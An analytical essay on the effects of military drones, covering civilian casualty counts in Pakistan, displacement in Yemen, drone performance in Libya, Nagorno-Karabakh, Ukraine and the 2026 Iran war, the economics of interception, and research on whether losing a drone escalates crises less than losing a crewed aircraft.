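Much of the gap between the counts comes from disagreement over who was a militant. Rigterink notes that American officials tended to assume that men of fighting age were combatants, though the government denied in 2016 that it counted all of them this way. Officials also had drone video and intercepted calls that journalists never saw. Journalists and local researchers could talk to witnesses, but militants often sealed off strike sites, and Pakistani newspapers printed high figures without evidence. The government published only totals, so outsiders could not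 compare the counts strike by strike.

A single strike can considerably change the civilian death toll. In late 2006, a strike in Bajaur district killed about 80 people. New America counts them as civilians, according to Butt, and they make up at least a quarter of its civilian total for Pakistan. Walsh appears to describe the same strike, but identifies the dead as members of a local insurgent group.

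Estimates of precision vary just as widely. Walsh cites a study by Avery Plaw and Matthew Fricker that found that strikes in Pakistan killed 19 to 26 militants for each confirmed civilian. The study counted people whose status was unclear separately, which helps explain the high ratio. Another well-known study estimated that civilians were 32 per cent of those killed between 2004 and 2010, or about two militants for each civilian.

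### Compared with jets and ground troops

Plaw and Fricker compared drones with the Pakistani army's operations, other American attacks in Pakistan and Israel's targeted killings. They found that drones killed the fewest civilians for each militant killed. But civilian deaths are hard to count in all these conflicts, and part of the difference may come from how each source classified the dead.

A comparison from Afghanistan gave the opposite result. Larry Lewis, an American military analyst with access to classified data, found that drone strikes there between mid-2010 and mid-2011 caused ten times as many civilian casualties as strikes by crewed jets, the *Guardian* reported in 2013. Lewis pointed to fighter pilots' greater training in avoiding civilian harm. But jets may be worse at reducing violence. Johnston and Sarbahi cite research by Jason Lyall in which air strikes in Afghanistan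 led to more insurgent attacks on foreign troops. For drones alone, the link was statistically insignificant in five of six tests.

The rules for approving a strike affect precision as much as the aircraft does. *Double Standards* (2021) attributes the fall in civilian deaths in Pakistan more to Obama's "near certainty" rule than to better technology. Crews can still misidentify people, as they did in Syria in 2016. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. Their missile hit the car they had aimed at and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

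Ground troops can check identities and take prisoners, which a drone cannot do, but a ground war can kill far more people. *War Related Death and Injury in Pakistan, 2004-2011* (Crawford, 2011) estimates that Pakistan's overlapping conflicts killed about 35,600 people from 2004 to 2010, and drones killed a small fraction of them.

If Mir and Moore are right, the strikes prevented roughly 600 to 1,000 casualties a year in the tribal areas. That is similar to or higher than the estimated number of civilians that drones killed in Pakistan over the whole campaign. But casualties normally include the wounded, and the estimate of prevented casualties excludes any extra attacks in the cities. The villagers who died in the strikes were also often not the people the strikes protected.

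### People who flee

Drone strikes can drive people from their homes even when they kill no civilians. In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) tracked the phones of about six million Yemenis through 74 American strikes between 2010 and 2012. About 5 per cent of the people who had used a phone within 24 km of a strike, or some 4,500 people, left the area for at least a day. About a quarter of those who left stayed away for more than a month.

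In March 2012, a strike on a mountain near the Yemeni town of Ja'ar reportedly killed 18 al Qaeda fighters and no civilians. Roughly 5 per cent of people nearby left within a day, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*. Five other violent events in Yemen, including bombings, displaced 1.7 per cent of people nearby on average. Five events are too few for a firm comparison. People may fear an unseen aircraft more, though, because they do not know when it will strike again.

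The true number of displaced people is probably higher, because the data cover only about half of Yemeni adults. Some people may have been fleeing the war between al Qaeda and Yemen's government, though Bertolotti and colleagues checked that the strikes did not coincide with known al Qaeda attacks or American ground operations.

### Suppressing attacks without winning

None of the studies shows that strikes defeat an armed group. American drones killed three leaders of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009, 2013 and 2018, but the group survived and stepped up its attacks again after 2021. The United States carried out more air and drone strikes in Afghanistan than in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia combined, yet the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as American forces left. A year later a CIA drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, al Qaeda's leader, in a house in the city. The United States could still reach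 him without troops in the country, but he had been able to live in the capital under Taliban rule.

In September 2014 Obama cited Yemen and Somalia as places where the United States had succeeded by killing terrorists from the air while supporting partners on the ground. Less than two weeks later, Houthi rebels seized Yemen's capital, and the government that had cooperated with the strikes soon fell. Ground offensives in 2012 and 2016, supported by American strikes, drove Al Qaeda's Yemeni branch out of the towns it had captured, but the group still operates in the country.

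These outcomes do not prove that the strikes failed, because Yemen's war and the fall of Kabul had many other causes. According to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023), the United States had also narrowed its aims, concentrating on threats to its own interests and leaving local partners to defeat the groups. By that standard the record is better, since al Qaeda has not carried out another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. But tighter border security and better intelligence also helped, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the drones.

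A campaign of strikes to manage a threat has no obvious end, particularly if each strike suppresses violence only briefly. American forces first attacked militants in Somalia from the air in 2007, and they had acknowledged 46 strikes there in 2026 by the time the Irregular Warfare Initiative published its count.

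## Are drones useful only against weak opponents?

Al-Shabaab and the Pakistani Taliban could hide from American drones but could rarely shoot one down. Sceptics argue that this explains why drones did so well in those campaigns, and the same aircraft would fail against a state with working air defences. If they are right, a government preparing for war with another state has little to gain from a larger drone fleet.

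*Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states. The armed drones of that time flew low and slowly, so air defences could easily destroy them, and they depended on a radio or satellite link that an enemy could jam. On this view, they could operate only against opponents who could do neither.

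In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), an article for a wider audience, the three political scientists argued that drones could not take or hold territory and were poor tools for threatening another state, because a threat works only if the side making it can carry it out. They expected drones to remain useful against terrorists and warned that dictators could also use them against their own citizens. A dictator who wants to crush a protest with troops needs many soldiers willing to fire on the crowd, but a handful of loyal drone operators might be enough.

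This was a fair description of the Predator, the Reaper and their foreign equivalents, which almost a dozen states then owned. Horowitz and his co-authors limited the claim to that generation and said that speed, stealth or swarms could change this. "The consequences could change dramatically as technical advancements occur over time," they wrote, as quoted in Disanto (2016), *Researcher illustrates impact of drone usage in areas of conflict*. They also knew about small explosive drones, since Islamic State had just killed two Kurdish soldiers with one, but they discussed them as weapons for militants. Drones that destroy themselves in their first attack don't have to survive the flight home, and if they are cheap enough, their owner can afford to lose most of them on the way to the target.

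### Libya

In 2019 and 2020 two Libyan factions fought over Tripoli, the capital. Turkey backed the government that the United Nations recognised, while Russia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates backed General Khalifa Haftar's forces. Foreigners supplied and flew the armed drones on both sides. By November 2019 observers had recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes, and a UN envoy called the conflict "the largest drone war in the world".

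*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that both sides in Libya's civil war lost large numbers of aircraft. Between May and July 2019, Turkey sent the government twelve Bayraktar TB2s, propeller drones that are smaller and much cheaper than the Reaper. Haftar's forces destroyed nearly all of them within months, using Russian-made Pantsir short-range missiles from the UAE. In November, Turkey brought in surface-to-air missiles, which shot down Haftar's drones, and a powerful jammer, which blinded his radars so that new TB2s could strike again. In May 2020, Haftar's crews learned to switch off their radars and aim with cameras, and they shot down several more TB2s, but by then his forces were losing the battle for Tripoli.

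The government side won even though it lost 22 of its 24 drones, while Haftar lost between a third and a half of his. Calcara and colleagues credit the win mainly to Turkey's air defences, its jammers and the Syrian fighters it sent, who numbered about 15,000 by the summer of 2020.

The political scientist Jason Lyall drew a different lesson from the same war. His December 2020 essay, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, argued that states could make up for the weakness of each drone by sending many. A TB2 cost about $5 million and a Pantsir about $14 million, so trading one for one favoured the drone's owner. Lyall also pointed to northern Syria, where TB2s destroyed dozens of Syrian tanks and air defence vehicles after an air strike killed 36 Turkish soldiers in February 2020. Russia then asked for a ceasefire on Syria's behalf. Calcara and colleagues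 reply that the targets lay minutes from the Turkish border and that Syrian crews had done little to hide their missiles.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other states recognised as Azerbaijani but that Armenian forces had controlled since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan had TB2s and more than 200 Israeli one-way attack drones. It also flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards the Armenian lines as bait. Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes, and one-way attack drones then dived on them. Azerbaijan destroyed around 60 air defence systems early in the war, then many tanks and guns. Open-source researchers could confirm the loss of only two TB2s.

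Armenia was a state with an army and surface-to-air missiles, so its defeat is evidence against the claim that drones work only in counterinsurgency. But much of its equipment dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Some of its radars could not track small targets, and the TB2s flew too high for several of its missiles. Its air-defense systems also shared little data, so a crew that saw a drone often could not pass the target to one that could hit it. Armenia later had more success with a Russian jammer and newer missiles, but it had too few and brought them in too late.

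Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. It spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey helped run its drone campaign. The decisive battle was for the hilltop city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched through forests for five days and climbed cliffs to reach it. They then fought at close range in foggy streets, where a drone's camera is of little help.

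Whether the claim holds depends on what "weak" means. If it means poorer and less well armed, then Armenia was weak and the claim still stands. But some defenders of the claim call any army weak if its air defences fail, so no battlefield result could prove them wrong. A more testable version would predict that drones fail wherever the enemy has enough modern missiles, jammers and trained crews, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine.

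### The front line in Ukraine

At first the war seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. Ukrainian TB2 drones hit Russian columns in the first weeks of 2022's invasion, but once Russia had organised its air defences, Ukraine rarely risked the drones near the front. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara and colleagues, July 2022) argued that enthusiasts paid too little attention to how vulnerable such drones are.

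Both armies turned to small drones instead. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Kateryna Hodunova of the Kyiv Independent. First-person-view drones accounted for the largest share. A third of the money would buy five million drones at $500 each.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that its drone units killed or seriously wounded about 211,600 Russian soldiers between January and July 2026, or about 30,000 a month (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July*). In June the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones caused over 90 per cent of Russian "losses" (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). The news site Censor.NET translated the same statement as 90 per cent of "hits" (*Defence Forces have struck more than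 800,000 enemy targets with drones*). Hits could include vehicles, buildings and other drones, so the figure may not be a share of casualties.

These numbers come from one side in the war and probably overstate the share of losses caused by drones. Drones film their own attacks, so their hits are easier to confirm than those of artillery. A drone may also be credited with destroying a vehicle that a mine had already stopped. But even a share far below 90 per cent would be remarkable, because Russia has some of the densest air defences and strongest jamming in the world.

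Air defence missiles are little help against such drones because a battery can't spare one for every $500 quadcopter, but cheaper defences such as jamming and nets stop many of them. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 short-range Russian drones in October 2026 alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Drone pilots have responded to jamming by sending the signal through optical fibre that unspools behind the drone, and increasingly by using terminal guidance.

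Losing a communications link can still cripple a drone force, as Russia found in February 2026. SpaceX stopped Russian forces from using its Starlink satellite internet service to control drones, and their ability to hit targets fell drastically, according to Fortune (2026). Ukrainian drones were soon damaging Russian oil sites and supply lines, while the Russian advance stalled and Ukraine regained some ground.

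Drones have not replaced the rest of the army. A Ukrainian member of parliament quoted in the Odessa Journal credited drones with 75 per cent of the Russian equipment destroyed, but said that artillery fire still makes soldiers think twice about advancing. Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that Fedorov has asked for longer-range shells because guns firing the older ones must stand inside the "kill zones" that drones patrol. His request suggests that drones cannot do the guns' work.

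### The contest over Ukraine's cities

Russia's one-way attack drones, such as the Shahed, have to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended territory. In early 2026 Ukraine began to use large numbers of interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that ram an attack drone or explode beside it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that these interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in a single week that month and then reduced its attacks.

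Russia was preparing jet-powered versions of the Shahed, which most interceptors could not catch. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. In September Ukraine shot down only 55 per cent of 2,730 jet drones. By early December it was stopping at least 80 per cent of them and at least 95 per cent of propeller-driven drones, its commander-in-chief said in Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. But F-16 fighters, which are short of missiles, accounted for 40 per cent of the jet drones shot down.

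The faster jet drones are harder to stop. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of them and neutralised 91 per cent of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jet drones and 70 others got past the defences, so nearly four-fifths of those that got through were jets.

Even when a defender destroys most of the drones, the rest can do a lot of damage. According to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, by the analyst Owl Insight (2026), Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in night attacks in November, and Ukraine destroyed about 82 per cent. That left more than 1,100, or nearly 40 a night, though some were probably decoys or crashed in fields. Together with ballistic missiles, the drones have made 2026 the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022.

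Russia's defence ministry claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, but Ukrainian drones continued to hit refineries and chemical plants. The ministry does not say how many drones Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate an interception rate.

### The raid on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small quadcopters. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorry drivers who reportedly knew nothing of the plan carried the cabins close to the bases. The roofs then opened by remote control, and pilots flew the drones out using Russia's mobile phone network.

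The SBU said it had attacked four bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, and hit 41 aircraft. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of about 20 hit and ten destroyed. Satellite images showed wrecked long-range bombers of types Russia no longer builds. Even on the lower estimate, drones worth perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars destroyed aircraft Russia cannot replace.

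The drones took off a few kilometres from their targets, so Russia's long-range radars and missiles hardly mattered. The raid shows that a weaker state can sometimes avoid strong air defences altogether, but it took about 18 months of secret preparation and used a method that works best the first time. It provides little evidence about whether drones can fly through such defences. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its war with Iran in a similar way, with agents inside Iran launching explosive drones at missile launchers and air defences.

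### Iran against Israel, then against its neighbours

Iran fired more than 1,000 drones at Israel in the twelve-day war in June 2025, and they achieved almost nothing. Israel defended itself successfully with help from the United States, European countries and Gulf Arab states, according to Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute. Iran is about 1,000 km from Israel at the nearest point. A propeller-driven Shahed takes more than five hours to fly that far, which gives fighter pilots plenty of time to find it.

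The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By the ceasefire on 7 April, Iran and its allies had launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones, half of them at the UAE, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Defenders stopped about 90 per cent, about the same share as Ukraine in those weeks. But many Gulf ports, airports and fuel depots are only 100 to 300 km from Iranian launch sites. The few hundred drones that got through did more economic harm than Russia's 10,000 did in the same period. Together with Iran's missiles, they cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent and stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

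Iran also learned from its early attacks. It began with large waves against well-known buildings, then sent smaller groups against radars, telecommunications sites and parked military aircraft. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first week's drones more as a way to disrupt infrastructure and use up expensive interceptors than as a way to cause military damage.

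The drones did not protect Iran. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets there in the first month, according to Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. They flew over much of the country with little opposition and bombed factories, storage sites and launch sites. US officials later estimated that they had damaged or destroyed up to 85 per cent of Iran's drones and drone industry, though only about a third was confirmed in intelligence reports in late March. Iran was still carrying out 20 to 50 launches a day in early April. Analysts disagree about how soon it can recover. The Washington Institute expected it to restore much of its force from hidden stocks and small workshops, but Lamson (2026) is more doubtful in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*.

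Drones therefore let Iran hurt countries under American protection, but they could not stop the bombing. The United States found Iran's Shahed drone useful enough to copy, and its forces now have LUCAS, which CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* describes as a clone.

### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

A Shahed costs Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), while the American missiles that shoot it down cost millions. The newest Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to recent US Army budgets. An interceptor drone costs about $5,000, according to Stephen N R in *Iran war's new defence lesson*. The table applies these prices to an attack by 100 Shaheds, leaving out radars, launchers and crews.

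| Defence | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Defender's cost for each dollar the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile for each Shahed | $2–5 million | $400 million | $80–200 |
| Two interceptor drones for each Shahed | $2–5 million | $1 million | $0.20–0.50 |

Lyall argued in 2020 that attackers would keep their cost advantage until defenders adopted drones of their own. Ukraine did so, and the cost ratio shifted in its favour until Russia introduced the jet-powered Shahed.

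The cost ratio leaves out the damage done by drones that get through. Suppose that 100 Shaheds attack, that each one that gets through does $10 million of damage, and that missiles stop 90 per cent while interceptor drones stop only half. With missiles alone, the defender spends $400 million and suffers $100 million of damage, a total of $500 million. With interceptor drones alone, it spends $1 million and suffers $500 million of damage, a total of $501 million. The totals are almost the same, although the ratio for missiles is 400 times worse. Using interceptor drones first and then missiles against the remaining 50 Shaheds reduces the total to $251 million, which is why armies combine cheap and expensive defences.

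Missile supply is also a limit, even for a rich state that can afford to overpay for a while. Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 per cent, according to estimates from the think tank JINSA that Fox News reported in the middle of the 2026 war. Many of those missiles were probably fired at ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop, so each Patriot fired at a Shahed leaves one fewer to use against them.

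Defenders can also attack the launchers, as the United States and Israel did. Launches from Iran fell by more than 90 per cent in the first month, mostly for reasons other than the relative prices of drones and missiles. Ukraine has had less success at stopping Russian drones before launch, because Russia is much larger and can shoot back.

### Reapers over Yemen and Iran

The large remotely piloted aircraft debated in 2016 have done worse as opponents have acquired missiles. Yemen's Houthis, who have no modern air force, shot down seven Reapers during the American bombing campaign of spring 2025, three of them in one week, according to Responsible Statecraft. Counts over longer periods differ. The Washington Times (2026) gives 17 drones over nine years, while Antiwar.com's article on a *Bloomberg* report gives about 20 in 2024 and 2025 alone.

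Losses were much heavier in the war with Iran. The United States had about 185 Reapers outside its intelligence agencies when the war began and had lost at least 45 by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Each Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, so the losses came to at least $1.3 billion. Iranian forces and their allies shot down many of them, and others crashed after their communications link failed. Sceptics had pointed to both weaknesses a decade earlier.

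By October, a congressional count of American aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war had reached 81 (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*). Of these, 45 were Reaper drones (Army Recognition, 2026, *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War*).

Yet the head of the US Air Force called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player", according to The EurAsian Times (2026). Reapers searched for Iranian missile launchers and destroyed some. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, written early in the war, says using Reapers helped keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. Commanders evidently thought the work was worth the losses. But a fast jet is harder to hit and might have survived many of the same flights, so the drones didn't necessarily save 45 crews.

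The United States will find it hard to repeat this because, according to The Washington Times, no production line is making replacements. In July the Pentagon asked companies to design cheaper aircraft that they could build in large numbers, saying in its notice that relying on a few expensive ones was "unsustainable" against advanced air defences.

### Has there been a drone revolution?

Calcara and colleagues tested enthusiasts' claims that drones favour the attacker, help the weaker side to catch up and make close combat unnecessary. They rejected all three for Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In their account, air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft has to avoid the enemy's sensors, and a missile crew has to find the aircraft without revealing its own position. Drones face the same demands as jets, and they do well when skilled crews, jammers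 and other weapons support them. The study concentrates on aircraft over 600 kg, so it does not settle whether the same is true of small drones.

The war in Ukraine supports them on two of the three points. Drones have made it deadly for either side to gather troops and vehicles for an attack, which has helped whichever army is defending. Infantry still have to take and hold each trench. The race between Shaheds and interceptors also fits the idea of a contest between hiding and finding fairly well, with the advantage changing hands about three times in 2026.

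Their view that drones don't help the weaker side fits the evidence less well. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers and less money than Russia, has used cheap drones to make up for both shortages. Iran could not contest its own airspace but still disrupted trade across the Gulf. Neither country relied on drones alone, since Ukraine has had a great deal of Western money and intelligence, and Iran also fired ballistic missiles.

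None of these wars tests drones in a long conflict between two equally strong states with modern air defences. The war between Russia and Ukraine comes closest. India and Pakistan used hundreds of drones against each other in May 2025, but the fighting lasted only four days.

The 2016 claim still fits large remotely piloted aircraft, except that their usefulness depends on whether the opponent can shoot them down or jam them, which some weak opponents can. The Houthis are far poorer than Armenia was in 2020, yet they have shot down more large drones. A state can still use these aircraft against a defended country if it has already bombed most of the defences and will accept losing a quarter of its fleet, a loss few states could sustain.

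First-person-view drones are also useful against strong opponents. They have killed huge numbers of soldiers despite heavy jamming, though only within a few tens of kilometres of their pilots. One-way attack drones can work against well-defended states too, but only if their owner has thousands of them and valuable targets within reach. Iran had both in the Gulf in 2026. Against Israel in 2025, it had too few drones and the targets were too far away, so the drones made little difference.

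## Do drone incidents between states escalate less than incidents with crewed aircraft?

In peacetime, states fly drones along disputed borders and into rivals' airspace, and the rivals sometimes shoot them down. Whether such an incident escalates depends largely on how the drone's owner responds. Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that drones make governments more willing to start operations, but he also argues that losing a drone is less likely to start a wider fight than losing a crewed aircraft. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

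A government that loses an aircraft may retaliate out of anger or for practical reasons, such as destroying the missile battery that fired, discouraging the next attack or avoiding a reputation for weakness. If the aircraft had no crew, the government has less harm to prevent next time and less to be angry about. It can also keep the loss quiet more easily, because it has no prisoner to get back and no family to inform.

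### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested the idea in autumn 2017 with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams that each acted as planning staff at an American air headquarters. In the scenario, an American reconnaissance aircraft was flying over Dakastan, an invented ally, when Dakastan's hostile neighbour, Katunia, shot it down with a missile. Most of the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

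The table summarises the results in *Wargame of Drones*.

| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed sending forces to the crash site | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If three of the teams were aggressive and would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with so few teams.

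The discussions mostly fit the theory. People on teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams worried about their country's reputation more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and they all wanted to respond, proposing diplomatic protests, sanctions and shows of force. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again and planned to have fighter jets escort future drones. That would put pilots back within range of Katunia's missiles, so the next incident might well involve a crew.

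The teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the fighting. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another picked military hangars where it expected few casualties.

In the wargames, every loss of a crewed aircraft killed four people, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so deaths cannot explain the whole difference.

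The wargames have other limits. Every participant was planning for the United States, which has plenty of drones, and nobody played Katunia, so no one responded to the strikes that teams proposed. The Predator was also old, unarmed and cheap, at about $4 million compared with $17 million for the MC-12. One officer said losing a very sensitive aircraft might justify a raid or a strike, so a secret new drone might have produced a different result.

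More importantly, the games tested how a drone's owner reacts to losing it, but the country whose airspace it enters may react differently. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a paper by Woodhams and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a study in which American policymakers considered both situations. They regarded the loss of an American drone as quite different from the loss of a crewed aircraft, but were much less sure they would treat a foreign drone in American airspace differently from a foreign jet.

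States that show restraint when their drones are shot down may also encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that participants were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation.

### Turkey in 2015, Iran in 2019

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace from Syria, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. The next month, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, and Syrian rebels killed one of its crew as he parachuted. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, and it restricted trade and tourism with Turkey.

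The two incidents involved the same countries and the same border and happened within six weeks of each other, which makes them a rare natural comparison. But the bomber was a much larger and more important aircraft than the drone. It was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in that period, and Russia might have reacted more strongly to a second loss of any kind.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval surveillance drone worth about $130 million near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off air strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, because killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had also tracked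 a crewed American aircraft with 35 people aboard and had decided not to fire at it.

This is strong evidence that the lack of a crew affected both governments' decisions. It also shows that losing a drone can bring two countries within minutes of an air strike.

Governments do not always strike back when they lose a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large naval force nearby but never attacked. The Soviet capture of the U-2 pilot Gary Powers in 1960 led to no fighting, though it wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the U-2 had been a drone, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

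### Drones over NATO territory

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland one night in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot down several. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them but did not fire. The contrast fits the theory, since shooting at a drone does not risk killing a Russian pilot. Russia is not known to have retaliated with force for any of the drones it has lost over NATO countries.

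The incidents continued in 2026. In August, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Russian drone over Romania (The Jerusalem Post, *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*). In September, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. It was carrying explosives and had been in Lithuanian airspace for about half an hour (ABC News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares*, 2026). Two months later, NATO jets fired at another drone over Lithuania but failed to shoot it down (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

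Officials often do not know whose drone they are dealing with, whereas the crew of a lost aircraft can answer the radio. Lithuania did not say at first who had sent a drone that its allies shot down in September, and a drone that a NATO jet destroyed over Estonia in May turned out to be a stray from Ukraine.

Prosecutors identified three objects that fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November as Russian cruise missiles, according to Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*. Early reports, including PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), had described two missiles and a suspected drone. Poland's prime minister called the incident a likely provocation, but Poland did not request consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, although it had done so after the drones in 2025. Cruise missiles, like drones,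 have no crew, but they carry much larger warheads than most drones. Poland's caution therefore probably had less to do with the type of weapon than with its wish to avoid a war with Russia, and the same wish may explain much of NATO's restraint over drones.

The British newspaper *The Telegraph* argued that Russia might take Poland's mild response as a sign of division and an invitation to go further, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Putin sprawdza reakcje NATO. „The Telegraph” krytycznie o reakcji Polski* (2026). If so, restraint after one incident could make another more likely.

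NATO countries have also become readier to use force. Within days of the missile incident, Poland authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they held fire when it turned east (Vivdych, 2026, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*). Poland is also preparing a no-fly zone along its eastern border. On 2 December the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, backed Poland's right to shoot down Russian missiles while they are still over Ukraine. NATO has debated that idea for years and remains split (Katola, 2026, *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right*). None of the incidents has led to a battle, but together they may be moving NATO closer to firing at targets over Ukraine. A study that looked only for retaliation after each shootdown would miss such a shift.

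### When a drone incident grows

The drones lost in all these cases had killed nobody. In January 2020 an American Reaper killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, outside Baghdad airport. Iran responded by firing more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. That night, Iranian air defence crews expecting an American counterattack mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. Four years later, a drone belonging to an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by hitting more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

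Lin-Greenberg argues in his book that a drone attack also offends the target's honour less than one by a crewed aircraft. That may be true of a strike on an empty building, but it is hard to see in Iran's response to Soleimani's death. Lin-Greenberg also did not test drone attacks in his wargames.

Governments can also misread each other's intentions. The sender may regard a drone as a cautious choice, while the other side sees an invasion of its airspace and cannot tell whether the aircraft is armed. Woodhams and Borrie point out that rivals have had little chance to develop the shared expectations about drones that they have about other kinds of surveillance. They call the result inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that its rival will see the action as an escalation.

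Drone accidents add to the danger of escalation. More than 400 large American military drones crashed between 2001 and 2016, and they crashed at a far higher rate than crewed aircraft. In December 2017 India lost control of an unarmed drone, which crossed the disputed border with China and crashed. China accused India of invading its airspace, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

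An incident in Israel two months later escalated further. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. The incident became dangerous when Israel then sent crewed jets to bomb the site it believed had launched the drone. Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets, an F-16, and Israel responded with a larger wave of strikes.

*Wargame of Drones* acknowledges that repeated losses could also make a country less restrained, especially if it has few drones. A country that has lost three of its four drones may soon be unable to watch a hostile border, which would give it a practical reason to destroy the missiles that shot them down.

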